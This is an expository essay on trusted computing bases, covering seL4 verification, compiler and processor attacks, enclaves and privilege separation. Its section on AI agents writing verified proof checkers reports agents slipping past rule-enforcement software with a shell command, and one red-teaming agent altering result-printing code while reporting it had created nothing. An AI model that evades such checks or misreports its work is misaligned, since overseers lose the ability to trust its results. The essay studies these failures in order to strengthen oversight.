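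Encryption cannot stop the server from deleting the records or refusing to return them, so availability still depends on the server. Biggs and colleagues describe the same limit for network software. An application can encrypt and sign everything it sends, but compromised network software can still drop every packet. The application can reduce the risk of losing access to its records by storing copies on several servers, since none of them can read the data. The servers can still attempt traffic analysis using the size of the records and the times when the application requests them.

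*Reducing TCB size by using untrusted components* (2004) argues that many secure systems can use untrusted components by having small trusted programs, called wrappers, protect confidentiality and integrity. It disputes the view that hypervisors are the smallest base for such systems. Hypervisors of the time usually lacked a way for programs in different virtual machines to exchange messages, which made it harder to use untrusted components. A slightly larger base that supports messages can therefore make the whole TCB smaller, because more of the other software can be moved out of it.

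A wrapper works well for storage because a server can store data without understanding it. If an application has to process the data, its designers can separate the few security-critical operations from the rest of the program. *Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006) describes three such cases, including an email program that signs messages. The original applications had hundreds of thousands of lines of code and ran on millions of lines of system software. The critical parts had only tens of thousands of lines and ran on about 100,000 lines of system software.

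Lecture slides in TU Dresden's *Security Architectures* show how the email program is divided. Thunderbird, the ordinary mail program, runs with Linux on top of a microkernel, and neither has the user's signature key. When the user signs a message, Thunderbird sends the text to a separate signing program, which displays it, asks for the passphrase that unlocks the key, and returns the signature. The small trusted program that controls the screen is critical for the same reason as the ACCAT Guard's display. An attacker who takes over Linux can read any unencrypted mail and block outgoing messages, but cannot sign a message that the user has not approved.

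Encryption could also remove Rushby's print spooler from the part of the TCB that protects the documents' contents. If users' machines encrypted each document and only the printer had the key, the spooler could run at the lowest classification and delete files without an exemption. The program that encrypts secret documents would then need the exemption, because it would have to write its output to unclassified files. That program and the printer's decryption software would both be trusted, but neither would have to manage the print queue.

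## Verifying a small kernel, and what the proof still assumes

After designers shrink a kernel, someone still has to examine the code that remains trusted. Premise 4 is that people can do this far more thoroughly when there is little code. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes an early version of this idea in a 1967 talk by Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency. Peters wanted certification that the code taking over from a user's program was free of errors "for all possible inputs and timing". He thought people could have confidence in an operating system in which only a few well-tested units could access all of memory.

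Testing alone cannot meet that standard. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Formal verification covers every input at once, using a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel of the L4 family. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first correctness proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

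### From the specification to the C code

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code.

The abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code describe scheduling, which means choosing the program that runs next, in increasing detail. The abstract specification allows the kernel to choose any program that is ready to run. The executable specification takes the first program from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. The C code finds that program by following addresses through a list in memory. The researchers had to prove that both specifications allow every choice the C code makes.

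This relationship is called refinement. If B(X) is the set of all behaviours that description X allows, then

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

Anything true of every behaviour in the abstract specification is therefore true of the C code. People can find out whether the kernel ever lets a program write to memory without permission by studying the specification alone.

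About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved were about invariants, statements that must stay true as the kernel runs. For example, an invariant might be that each entry in a scheduling list contains the correct addresses of the next and previous entries. Any part of the kernel could break this invariant by writing to the wrong place, so the researchers had to check every operation, including those unrelated to scheduling.

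Klein and colleagues designed seL4 to keep verification manageable. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off, so other activity seldom interrupts an operation. It also leaves memory allocation decisions to a program outside the kernel. They acknowledged that this program is still in the TCB, but it can be verified separately.

### The cost of the proof

In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the original proof at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. Verifying 8,500 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof, about 24 for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The original work exposed more than a hundred defects in C code that people had already tested and used. Most were ordinary slips, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification.

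According to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. As a rough illustration, if specifications grow in proportion to code, a kernel ten times the size of seL4 would take 1,100 person-years to verify, and the 26 million lines of Linux would take about 100 million. If Linux consisted of 3,060 independent modules of seL4's size, verifying it would take about 34,000 person-years. Real kernels do not divide so neatly, because their parts depend on one another.

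These figures strongly support premise 4 for proofs that people write by hand. Small kernels without such a proof remain at risk, as the earlier estimates suggested. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A correct kernel can still permit harm, just as a perfect monitor can enforce the wrong policy. The seL4 researchers therefore then proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality. The integrity result carries over to the C code by refinement.

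Confidentiality is harder to prove because, as Schneider's work on monitors showed, one cannot tell from a single run whether a program leaks a secret. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to return any number from 1 to 10. Code that always returns a secret number in that range satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The researchers had to remove such choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality.

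The theorems apply only if someone sets the system up correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* gives two of the conditions. Components that should be isolated must not have write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate domains. On some versions, developers can describe the intended permissions in a file, and a verified program sets up the system to match the file.

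The proofs also do not cover every version of seL4. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from its *seL4 News* and from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor type | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
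| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intel x86, 64-bit | Yes, except an optimized route for common messages | No | No |

Each row applies to a particular combination of settings and hardware. In 2024, slides in the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification* showed that 18 of 32 configurations were verified. All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most computers now have several. One version of the kernel limits each program's processor time, which matters for availability. Its C code has been proved correct on RISC-V, and work on 64-bit Arm continues.

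The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a violation of the specification in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. People have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation promotes seL4, so it is not neutral, but its own release notes record serious bugs outside the proofs. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one that let a program crash the kernel on x86 machines that used an unverified feature for running virtual machines. The bug had been in the kernel since version 4.0.0.

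### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold:

- About 340 lines of assembly language, on Arm, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly.
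- Devices that can access memory directly are either absent or well behaved.
- For confidentiality, information leaks only through channels that the model includes, which leaves out timing.
- The rules of logic are consistent, and the proof software has checked this proof correctly.

By the membership test, the code and hardware in this list belong to the TCB. *Which code is verified*, a discussion among seL4 developers, explains that C code cannot be left out of the proof unnoticed. Each function in the kernel has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel.

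The seL4 kernel lets programs request maintenance of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, a program on 32-bit Arm could crash the kernel by making this request for a page that was no longer accessible. The bug affected verified configurations too, because the proof had assumed that cache maintenance was correct.

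The condition on devices rules out the uncontrolled direct memory access described earlier. Other hardware can restrict that access, but no verified configuration covers how the kernel handles that hardware. So the proof applies only if the owner verifies the driver of every device that can access memory directly.

The proof also assumes that the specification covers what users need, but it may leave out something, such as a record of who has read each file.

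### Compilers

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler was correct. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how an attacker could exploit that assumption:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
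3. He compiles this source code and installs the result.
4. He restores the compiler's original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But anyone who recompiles the compiler with the installed version gets another compiler with both changes, and it will add the password to the login program.

Attackers have since compromised other tools that turn source code into finished programs. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, describes how attackers put malicious code into SolarWinds updates, which about 18,000 organizations downloaded. In the compression software XZ Utils, someone altered the build scripts to insert code hidden in test files. Neither attack needed a malicious compiler, but reading the ordinary source code would not have been enough to find either.

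One defence is to verify the compiler. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The seL4 Foundation quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they had found no cases of wrong code.

The seL4 project instead checks the compiler's output. It compiles the kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and then a separate set of tools tries to prove that the machine code matches the meaning of the C code. A back door like Thompson's would make that proof fail.

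Heiser describes verification as taking both the compiler and the kernel out of the TCB, but under the definition by effect it removes only the compiler. If an enemy replaced the compiler, the tools would reject its output, so those tools take its place in the TCB. An enemy who replaced the running kernel could still break any policy it enforces. The kernel therefore stays in the TCB, even though the proof is very good evidence that the genuine kernel is trustworthy.

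### Processors

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited the way processors work ahead. A processor may carry out instructions before it knows whether the program should run them, then discard the results if it should not. Meltdown used this to read the kernel's memory:

1. The attacker's program tries to read a forbidden byte. The processor will refuse, but it first passes the value, say 65, to the next instructions.
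2. Those instructions use the value to load entry 65 of a table in the program's own memory.
3. The processor discards the results, but entry 65 stays in the cache.
4. The program times how long it takes to read each entry. Entry 65 is the fastest, so the secret byte was 65.

Spectre is a related attack that makes the processor run the victim's own code speculatively on secret data. In both attacks, the instructions give the results specified in the processor's manual, but their timing leaks information. The formal model leaves out timing, so seL4's confidentiality proof is valid but does not rule out this kind of attack.

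People can also verify parts of a processor's design. CHERI adds capabilities to the processor, which are addresses that carry limits on the memory they can reach. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs that the instruction set, including the version in Arm's experimental Morello processor, has its intended security properties. A flaw in the instruction set would affect every chip that follows it, and would probably be impossible to fix afterwards. However, the proofs do not show that a particular chip follows the design, and they cannot rule out physical faults such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of others.

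The firmware inside a chip can also undermine a verified kernel. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. The flaw, in the update process, could have let unverified firmware run. The same tests found a bug in the Rust compiler, which systems such as safeL4 rely on to keep components apart.

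### Where verified code meets other code

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together to provide one service. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified code around it. In one system, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the program used a protocol that sometimes does.

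The bugs do not refute the proofs, which apply only if their assumptions hold, but they do suggest checking those assumptions next. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The seL4 developers have taken a similar approach, auditing the code that the proofs leave out for version 17.0.0. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported a number of the problems they fixed.

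### Enclaves

Few organizations can replace Linux or a cloud company's hypervisor with a verified kernel. Enclaves offer another way to stop relying on that software. An enclave is an area of memory that the processor protects even from the kernel. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, and later Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine.

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program in the enclave. The customer checks the signature against the processor maker's records before sending any secrets.

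Suppose the doctor's practice moves its web server to a cloud company. Without an enclave, the company's hypervisor and administrators are in the TCB for the confidentiality of the test results. An enclave is supposed to remove them, but the practice then has to rely on the processor maker to design the encryption correctly, supply sound firmware and protect the signing keys. The web server program stays in the TCB, and availability still depends on the cloud company, which can switch the machine off.

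Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that enclaves do not always remove the cloud company from the TCB. In some, an attacker with physical access put a cheap device between the processor and its memory. The encryption turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so the attacker could recognize repeated values. Some processors also accepted old data that the attacker had put back, much as a dishonest file server can return old records. Some attackers extracted signing keys, which let them forge attestations for programs running outside any enclave.

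In other attacks, a malicious hypervisor could exploit a flaw in the processor without physical access to the machine. Processor makers can often correct such flaws with new firmware. But they generally treat attacks on the memory connection as outside what their enclaves protect against, so a customer who is worried about the cloud company's own staff can't rely on enclaves to stop those attacks.

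### Small checkers for large provers

A million-line proof must itself be checked. The seL4 researchers used Isabelle/HOL, a large program that helps people construct proofs. Only a small core of it can declare something a theorem. The rest can search for proofs by any method, and a bug there may waste time but cannot make the core accept a false step. Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate small program to check.

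The same arrangement works for solvers, programs that search automatically for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. If it reports that none exists, there is nothing to test. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two settings, x and y, each of which is on or off:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
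4. x is off or y is off.

The solver supplies a certificate with two further steps to show that no combination works. Step 5 states that x is on and cites conditions 1 and 2. To check this, the checker sets x to off. Condition 1 then requires y to be on and condition 2 requires y to be off, so x must be on. Step 6 states that the conditions contradict each other and cites step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. With x on, condition 3 requires y to be on and condition 4 requires y to be off.

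With millions of conditions, the hard part is finding which ones to combine. The certificate contains that information, so the checker does not have to search and can be much smaller than the solver.

Small checkers can still be wrong. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker, parsed numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it read −010 as −8 and accepted a false proof. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, and so produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself, which makes the code that reads it part of the TCB.

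Philipp also found wrong answers from z3, one of the solvers that the seL4 project uses to compare machine code with C. These involved finite sets or unusual settings, so they are not evidence of an error in seL4. The seL4 Foundation had already rated z3 as providing less assurance than Isabelle.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's November 2026 study tested whether AI agents could write verified checkers that nobody had to take on faith. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the specifications, proofs and code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the proofs or code.

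For each type of certificate, agents wrote a specification and a proof in Isabelle, which generated a slow reference checker. For all but one type, other agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, which turns questions about Rust programs into conditions for z3 to check. Other software stopped agents from changing a specification after its review, and each result came with a list of what was still trusted.

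Verus relies on z3, so the agents modified z3 to produce certificates and ran the new checkers on them. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, three of which were the fast checkers themselves. The other 17 were small examples from the same project, so this is weak evidence of how the method would handle other people's software.

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers. Much less of the project's own code stayed trusted:

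| Trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 |
| Input and control code for the reference checkers | 5,649 |
| Input code for one fast checker | 1,659 |
| Input and output code for the fast checkers | 1,150 |
| Tools that enforce the rules on agents | 1,357 |
| Total | 14,899 |

The total is larger than seL4, and it leaves out the Isabelle core, the compilers, the part of Verus that interprets Rust, the operating system and the hardware. The person had to review only the first two rows, about 5,100 lines. Nobody read the trusted input code, although the agents tested it heavily.

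The agents' own checks repeatedly missed serious errors. A specification for a language that Verus uses internally failed four of six reviews, although the agents' tool had reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, an agent found that two programs interpreted a specially written name differently, which let a false claim pass as verified. In another component, reviewers deliberately introduced 18 errors into the input code, and the original tests missed 15. Three of the 15 could have led to false results, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". One altered checker printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected, yet it passed verification because the checker's own proof did not yet cover the code that printed the result.

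Philipp then planted 61 defects to see which safeguards would stop them. The verified checker and the tool that validated Verus's translation stopped all 44 aimed at them. The ordinary software that enforced the project's rules let through 14 of the other 17. For example, it blocked agents from changing a specification with an editor but not with a common shell command. After repairs, it stopped all 17, but the repairs had targeted those same defects.

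That software also ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could have altered both a protected file and the record used to detect changes. One agent asked to attack the system changed the code that prints results, then reported that it had created nothing. To remove the agents from the TCB, the enforcement software would have to run where they cannot modify it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

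Philipp's reviewing agents worked separately, but nearly all of them used the same model, so they could miss the same errors, much as separate programs can share a faulty library. This risk is smaller for proofs, which different tools check, than for specifications and input code.

Other work shows that proofs are becoming easier to produce. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes a project in which Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for 123 software libraries. A separate program, Rocq, checked them. The proofs cover only certain properties, such as the absence of crashes under stated conditions, for programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version of Linux. Nobody could read 180 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on Rocq and on the statements it checked.

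If proofs become easy enough to produce, verifying a large TCB may become possible, which would weaken premise 4. People would still have to decide what to prove, and a larger system usually needs a larger specification. In the Anthropic tests that Help Net Security describes, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find 21 known bugs by reasoning informally about whether code was correct. It found 8 when it had to work out the intended rules from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rules.

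## Evidence that smaller privileged parts limit damage

A proof that a kernel is correct doesn't show how much damage the kernel would prevent when the software around it fails. To estimate this, Biggs and colleagues worked out what each of the 115 critical Linux flaws on record in late 2017 would have done on a microkernel-based system. Other evidence comes from the OpenSSH login server, the Chromium browser and the qmail mail server, which their developers divided into parts with different privileges.

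### 115 critical flaws in Linux

The flaws came from the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each flaw has a standard severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm it can do. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

Biggs and colleagues imagined an operating system with all the functions of Linux, made of isolated programs running on seL4. They also imagined a bug-free application that needed only a network connection, file storage and a screen. Slides for their talk show that they decided for each flaw which program in this system would contain the faulty code, and then whether the application depended on that program. If it did, they worked out whether an attacker could breach the application's confidentiality, integrity or availability. They assumed the worst, so if a flaw's description mentioned that an attacker might run his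 own code, they assumed he could.

Two of the three authors scored each flaw independently, and the third settled any disagreement. They did not report how often the two scorers disagreed. There was too little information to classify three flaws, which left 112.

| Effect of the flaw on the imagined system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the application does not depend on the faulty program | 33 | 29% |
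| None, but only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of a service | 19 | 17% |
| Loss of confidentiality or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

The flaw in the OZWPAN wireless driver, described earlier, is one of the 33. The application does not use that driver, so an attacker who takes over the driver gains no way to harm the application.

One of the 12 bugs affected some Nexus phones. Linux mishandled memory pages that programs may execute but not read, and a malicious application could use the mistake to gain the kernel's privileges. A microkernel also has to manage pages, so it could contain the same mistake, but the seL4 proof rules this out.

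A flaw in Linux's ext4 file system could reveal every file or crash the kernel. On the imagined system, it would give an attacker control of only the file server. If the application encrypted its files, the attacker could still crash the server but could not read the files. Biggs and colleagues therefore described the flaw as a loss of availability. However, their table of scores also lists it as a loss of confidentiality and integrity, and they based their totals on the table. Correcting the entry would only change the totals from 19 and 43 to 20 and 42.

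Most of the 43 flaws let an attacker control the graphics processor, according to Heiser's *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a blog post about the study. The attacker could then change what appears on the screen and trick the user into typing a password. The five flaws in the last row include the one in the touchscreen driver that could replace a phone's firmware.

### The 96% figure

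Biggs and colleagues concluded that 107 of the 112 flaws (96%) would no longer be critical. They reasoned that these flaws would no longer give an attacker the whole system, but they did not report new scores. The 107 include the 43 that could still expose or corrupt an application's data, which can do serious harm even if the kernel is safe, for example when a patient's test results leak through a file server.

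The figure also includes the 12 flaws that only verification would eliminate. If an unverified microkernel had the same 12 flaws, 95 flaws (85%) would stop being critical.

We can get a better idea of the benefit by giving each kind of flaw a weight. Suppose that a flaw that gives an attacker the whole system does 1 unit of harm and a flaw that only stops a service does 0.1. Let w be the harm from a flaw that still costs confidentiality or integrity. The average harm per flaw on the verified system is then

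(19 × 0.1 + 43w + 5) / 112

compared with 1 on Linux. On an unverified microkernel with the same 12 mistakes, it is 12/112 higher.

| w | Verified microkernel | Unverified microkernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Even if the 43 flaws did almost as much harm as before, the microkernel would prevent about half of the total. If the classification is roughly right, the case for dividing the system therefore does not depend on the 96% figure.

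Graphics is probably the largest uncertainty in the classification. In the table of scores, 27 of the 43 flaws compromise integrity and availability but not confidentiality. If all 27 were graphics flaws, they would not affect an application without a screen, and the share of flaws eliminated on the verified system would rise from 40% to 64%. For this reason, Biggs and colleagues considered it cautious to assume that the application needs a screen. But graphics processors usually have direct memory access. Unless other hardware restricts that access, an attacker who controls the graphics driver may be able to overwrite the kernel, which the study does not discuss. If all 27 flaws allowed this, they would still be critical, and the share of flaws that are no longer critical would fall from 96% to 71%.

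Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The usual formula gives this result for 112 independent flaws:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 112) ≈ 0.09

However, the flaws were probably not independent. Seventy-four of the 115 have catalogue numbers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve of these have almost consecutive numbers and the same score, which suggests similar mistakes in the same code. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

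The scores may also be inconsistent. A reader commenting on Heiser's post pointed out that OZWPAN was a USB driver and asked why another USB flaw was still scored as making the application lose confidentiality and availability. More than five years later, Heiser could not reconstruct the reason.

Another reader asked whether a microkernel might make new kinds of attack possible. Heiser did not see how it could, but he acknowledged that keeping a real system modular might be harder than developers expected. He considered this risk low because people have plenty of experience with such systems. The study counts only the flaws in Linux, not those that would exist in the programs replacing its drivers and file systems. The Multics gates show that mistakes are common where unprivileged code calls privileged code.

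The study also assumes that the application distrusts the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files. Biggs and colleagues called this a best case. Most current applications do not take such precautions because they would gain little from them on Linux. The researchers wanted to find out how much security a microkernel could achieve, not how much existing applications would gain from moving to one.

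A third reader objected that no microkernel system could run all the software he used on firewalls and servers. Heiser replied that anyone who wanted full compatibility with Linux was stuck with Linux and its vulnerabilities, though a firewall needs only a few of its functions. The imagined system had all the functions of Linux, so it was more capable than any microkernel system this reader could have installed.

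Heiser had spent about 25 years improving microkernels, including seL4, and his co-authors were two undergraduates. People outside the seL4 project could usefully repeat the classification, perhaps with newer flaws, such as those from OpenAI's 2026 search that the Linux maintainers have fixed.

### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs root privileges for some tasks, such as checking passwords and starting a session in a user's name. It originally kept these privileges for the whole connection, so a bug almost anywhere in the server could make an attacker root. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described a way to divide the server that they called privilege separation:

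1. When someone connects, the server starts a privileged process, the monitor, which starts an unprivileged one, the child. The child handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and can reach only an empty directory, where it cannot create files.
2. The server has to prove its identity with a secret key. The child never receives this key. It sends the monitor the data to sign, and the monitor returns a signature.
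3. The child asks the monitor whether the user name is valid and then whether the password is correct. The monitor accepts each type of request only at the right stage, and some only once. It shuts down if the child makes a forbidden request.
4. After a successful login, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the user's own privileges.

An attacker who takes over the child before logging in still needs a password that the monitor will accept. If he takes over the new child after logging in, he can do only what he could already do as that user. Each connection has its own processes, and the operating system prevents one child from interfering with another.

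Dividing the program took few code changes and had little effect on its speed. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. On a laptop of the time, a login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and sending a 10 MB file without compression took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the variation between measurements.

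Including the library code it used, the server still had 8,391 lines that ran with special privileges and 17,589 that did not. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not give an attacker extra privileges. Their estimate assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code, but Chou and colleagues found that this was not true of Linux. The monitor accounted for only 900 of the privileged lines. Almost half of the privileged lines were in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that other people maintain.

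Provos and colleagues also examined five earlier flaws that could give an attacker root access. An attacker could exploit three of them without logging in: one in code that processed network packets, one in a method of checking users' identities, and one in the compression library zlib. Privilege separation would have denied the attacker root access in all five cases, including the zlib flaw, which nobody could have found by auditing OpenSSH's own code.

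This is better evidence than the Linux study provides, because the divided program existed and its developers could not have designed the division around some of the flaws, which were unknown when they wrote the program. But five flaws is a small sample, and the program's own designers assessed them.

The developers have since made privilege separation mandatory, according to a guide included with OpenSSH (2026). Version 10.4, released in July 2026, has stricter checks on the data that the processes exchange, to make it harder for an attacker who has taken over one process to attack another.

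OpenSSH's privileged code has also had serious flaws. In 2024, researchers disclosed regreSSHion, which could let an attacker gain root on some Linux systems without logging in. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH* describes another flaw, in versions before 10.3, involving the rules about which identities may use an account. It could let someone with a login gain root. Privilege separation cannot correct a wrong decision about whom to let in. In the 2003 design, the monitor makes that decision, so the code for it is in the TCB no matter how restricted the child process is.

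### Chromium

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) explains how developers divided Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. A rendering engine of about 1,000,000 lines of code turns web pages into images. It runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keep it from reading or writing the user's files. A "browser kernel" of about 700,000 lines manages files, windows and network connections. Despite its name, it is an ordinary program, not part of the operating system's kernel.

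The rendering engine does most of the work that has led to vulnerabilities, such as interpreting pages and decoding images. It decodes even the small icon that a website supplies for its tab. The browser kernel downloads the icon, sends it to the rendering engine and receives a simple bitmap back.

Some websites need access to a file, for example when a user attaches a photograph to an email. The browser kernel displays the list of files and lets the rendering engine upload only those the user selects. As in Hardy's solution for the compiler, the user gives permission to use a file by choosing it.

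To test the design, Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium each one would have been in.

| Part of Chromium | All vulnerabilities | Those that let an attacker run his own code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
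| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have reduced the harm from the 38 flaws in the rendering engine, which made up 70% of the flaws that let an attacker run his own code. Moving more of the browser into the sandbox would have helped much less, because eight of the 11 flaws in the browser kernel came from failing to check information before passing it to the operating system, and some privileged part of the browser has to pass that information on.

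Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) warned in a blog post that the number of vulnerabilities is not an ideal measure of security. Browser makers also counted vulnerabilities differently. A single Firefox entry in the CVE list often covered 20 or 30 bugs, while companies that kept their source code private did not have to list flaws they found themselves.

Barth and colleagues also described a flaw they found in Chromium after building the sandbox. A malicious page could make the rendering engine request a file from the user's disk, or a page from another website, and then read whatever was returned. The browser kernel refused requests for files but allowed requests for other sites' pages, because ordinary pages often include material from other sites.

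The rendering engine was therefore outside the TCB for the user's files but inside it for the user's web accounts. An attacker who took over the engine could read all the passwords saved in the browser and the cookies for every website. With the cookies, he could impersonate the user on sites where the user had logged in. The 70% figure covers only harm to the rest of the computer. Plug-ins such as Flash Player were also in the TCB, because by default they ran outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges.

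Google later added Site Isolation, which puts pages from different websites into separate rendering processes. Reis (2019), in *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, presented it together with Spectre, the attack that made it more urgent. Spectre could let a page read other data in its own process, so keeping another site's data there was unsafe even if the rendering engine had no bugs. By 2019, Chrome had more than 5 million lines of C++ code.

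Attackers still sometimes escape the sandbox. Spies did so through a flaw in Chrome for Windows before Google fixed it in March 2025. To take over a computer from a web page, they also needed a way to run their own code in the rendering engine. Without the sandbox, running that code would have been enough.

### qmail

Daniel Bernstein began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he assessed which of his precautions had worked.

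Much of qmail runs in separate processes, and several of its programs have their own accounts. To deliver a message, qmail starts a program with the recipient's privileges. The operating system then checks whether the recipient may read the file of delivery instructions. Sendmail made this check in its own code, which had quite a few bugs.

In 1997, Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, excluding denial of service and faults in other software. Ten years later, he reported that nobody had found one, and raised the offer to $1,000. He knew of only four bugs in the 1.0 releases, whereas Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds for versions from the same period. The last version of qmail had 124,540 words of code, compared with 232,188 in the Sendmail version of May 1998.

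Bernstein attributed qmail's security record to its having few bugs, which he credited to careful programming and a small amount of code. He concluded that restricting privileges "didn't help at all". An attacker who took over qmail-remote, the program that sends messages to other machines, could have stolen or altered all outgoing mail. Almost all of qmail's code could affect users' mail or files, so almost all of it was in the TCB.

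Bernstein argued that designers should aim to reduce the amount of trusted code, which is different from reducing privileges. In his example, researchers had prevented the program that looked up internet addresses for the Netscape browser from accessing the disk. A bug in that program could still let an attacker redirect the user's web connections, so it still needed fixing.

Bernstein's example of how to do this was a program that decompresses pictures, restricted much like the photograph program described earlier. An attacker who takes it over can only choose what the output looks like, which the attacker could already do by supplying a different picture. Bernstein's student Ariel Berkman divided almost all of a picture viewer into small programs of this kind.

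Much of Bernstein's disagreement with supporters of least privilege disappears if we specify a separate TCB for each security policy. Preventing Netscape's address program from accessing the disk removed the program from the TCB for the user's files, but not from the TCB for the user's web connections. Bernstein gave the improvement little credit because he wanted systems with no security holes. Owners who expect some holes to remain still have good reason to limit what each hole can expose. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a blog post about his paper, makes this point by contrasting an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' card details.

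A flaw in qmail later showed that both views had merit. In 2005, Georgi Guninski reported three bugs that could occur when qmail handled very large amounts of data. Bernstein denied that they were security holes, saying that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the program that receives mail. *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), by the security company Qualys, explains that the same bugs affected the program that delivers mail to users. Every qmail package that Qualys checked limited the receiving program's memory, but none limited the delivery program's. By sending a message, an attacker could run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

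Qmail's separate accounts limited the damage by keeping the attacker from becoming root. But the attacker could still read and change ordinary users' mail and files. Bernstein had said that only bug-free code could prevent this kind of harm.

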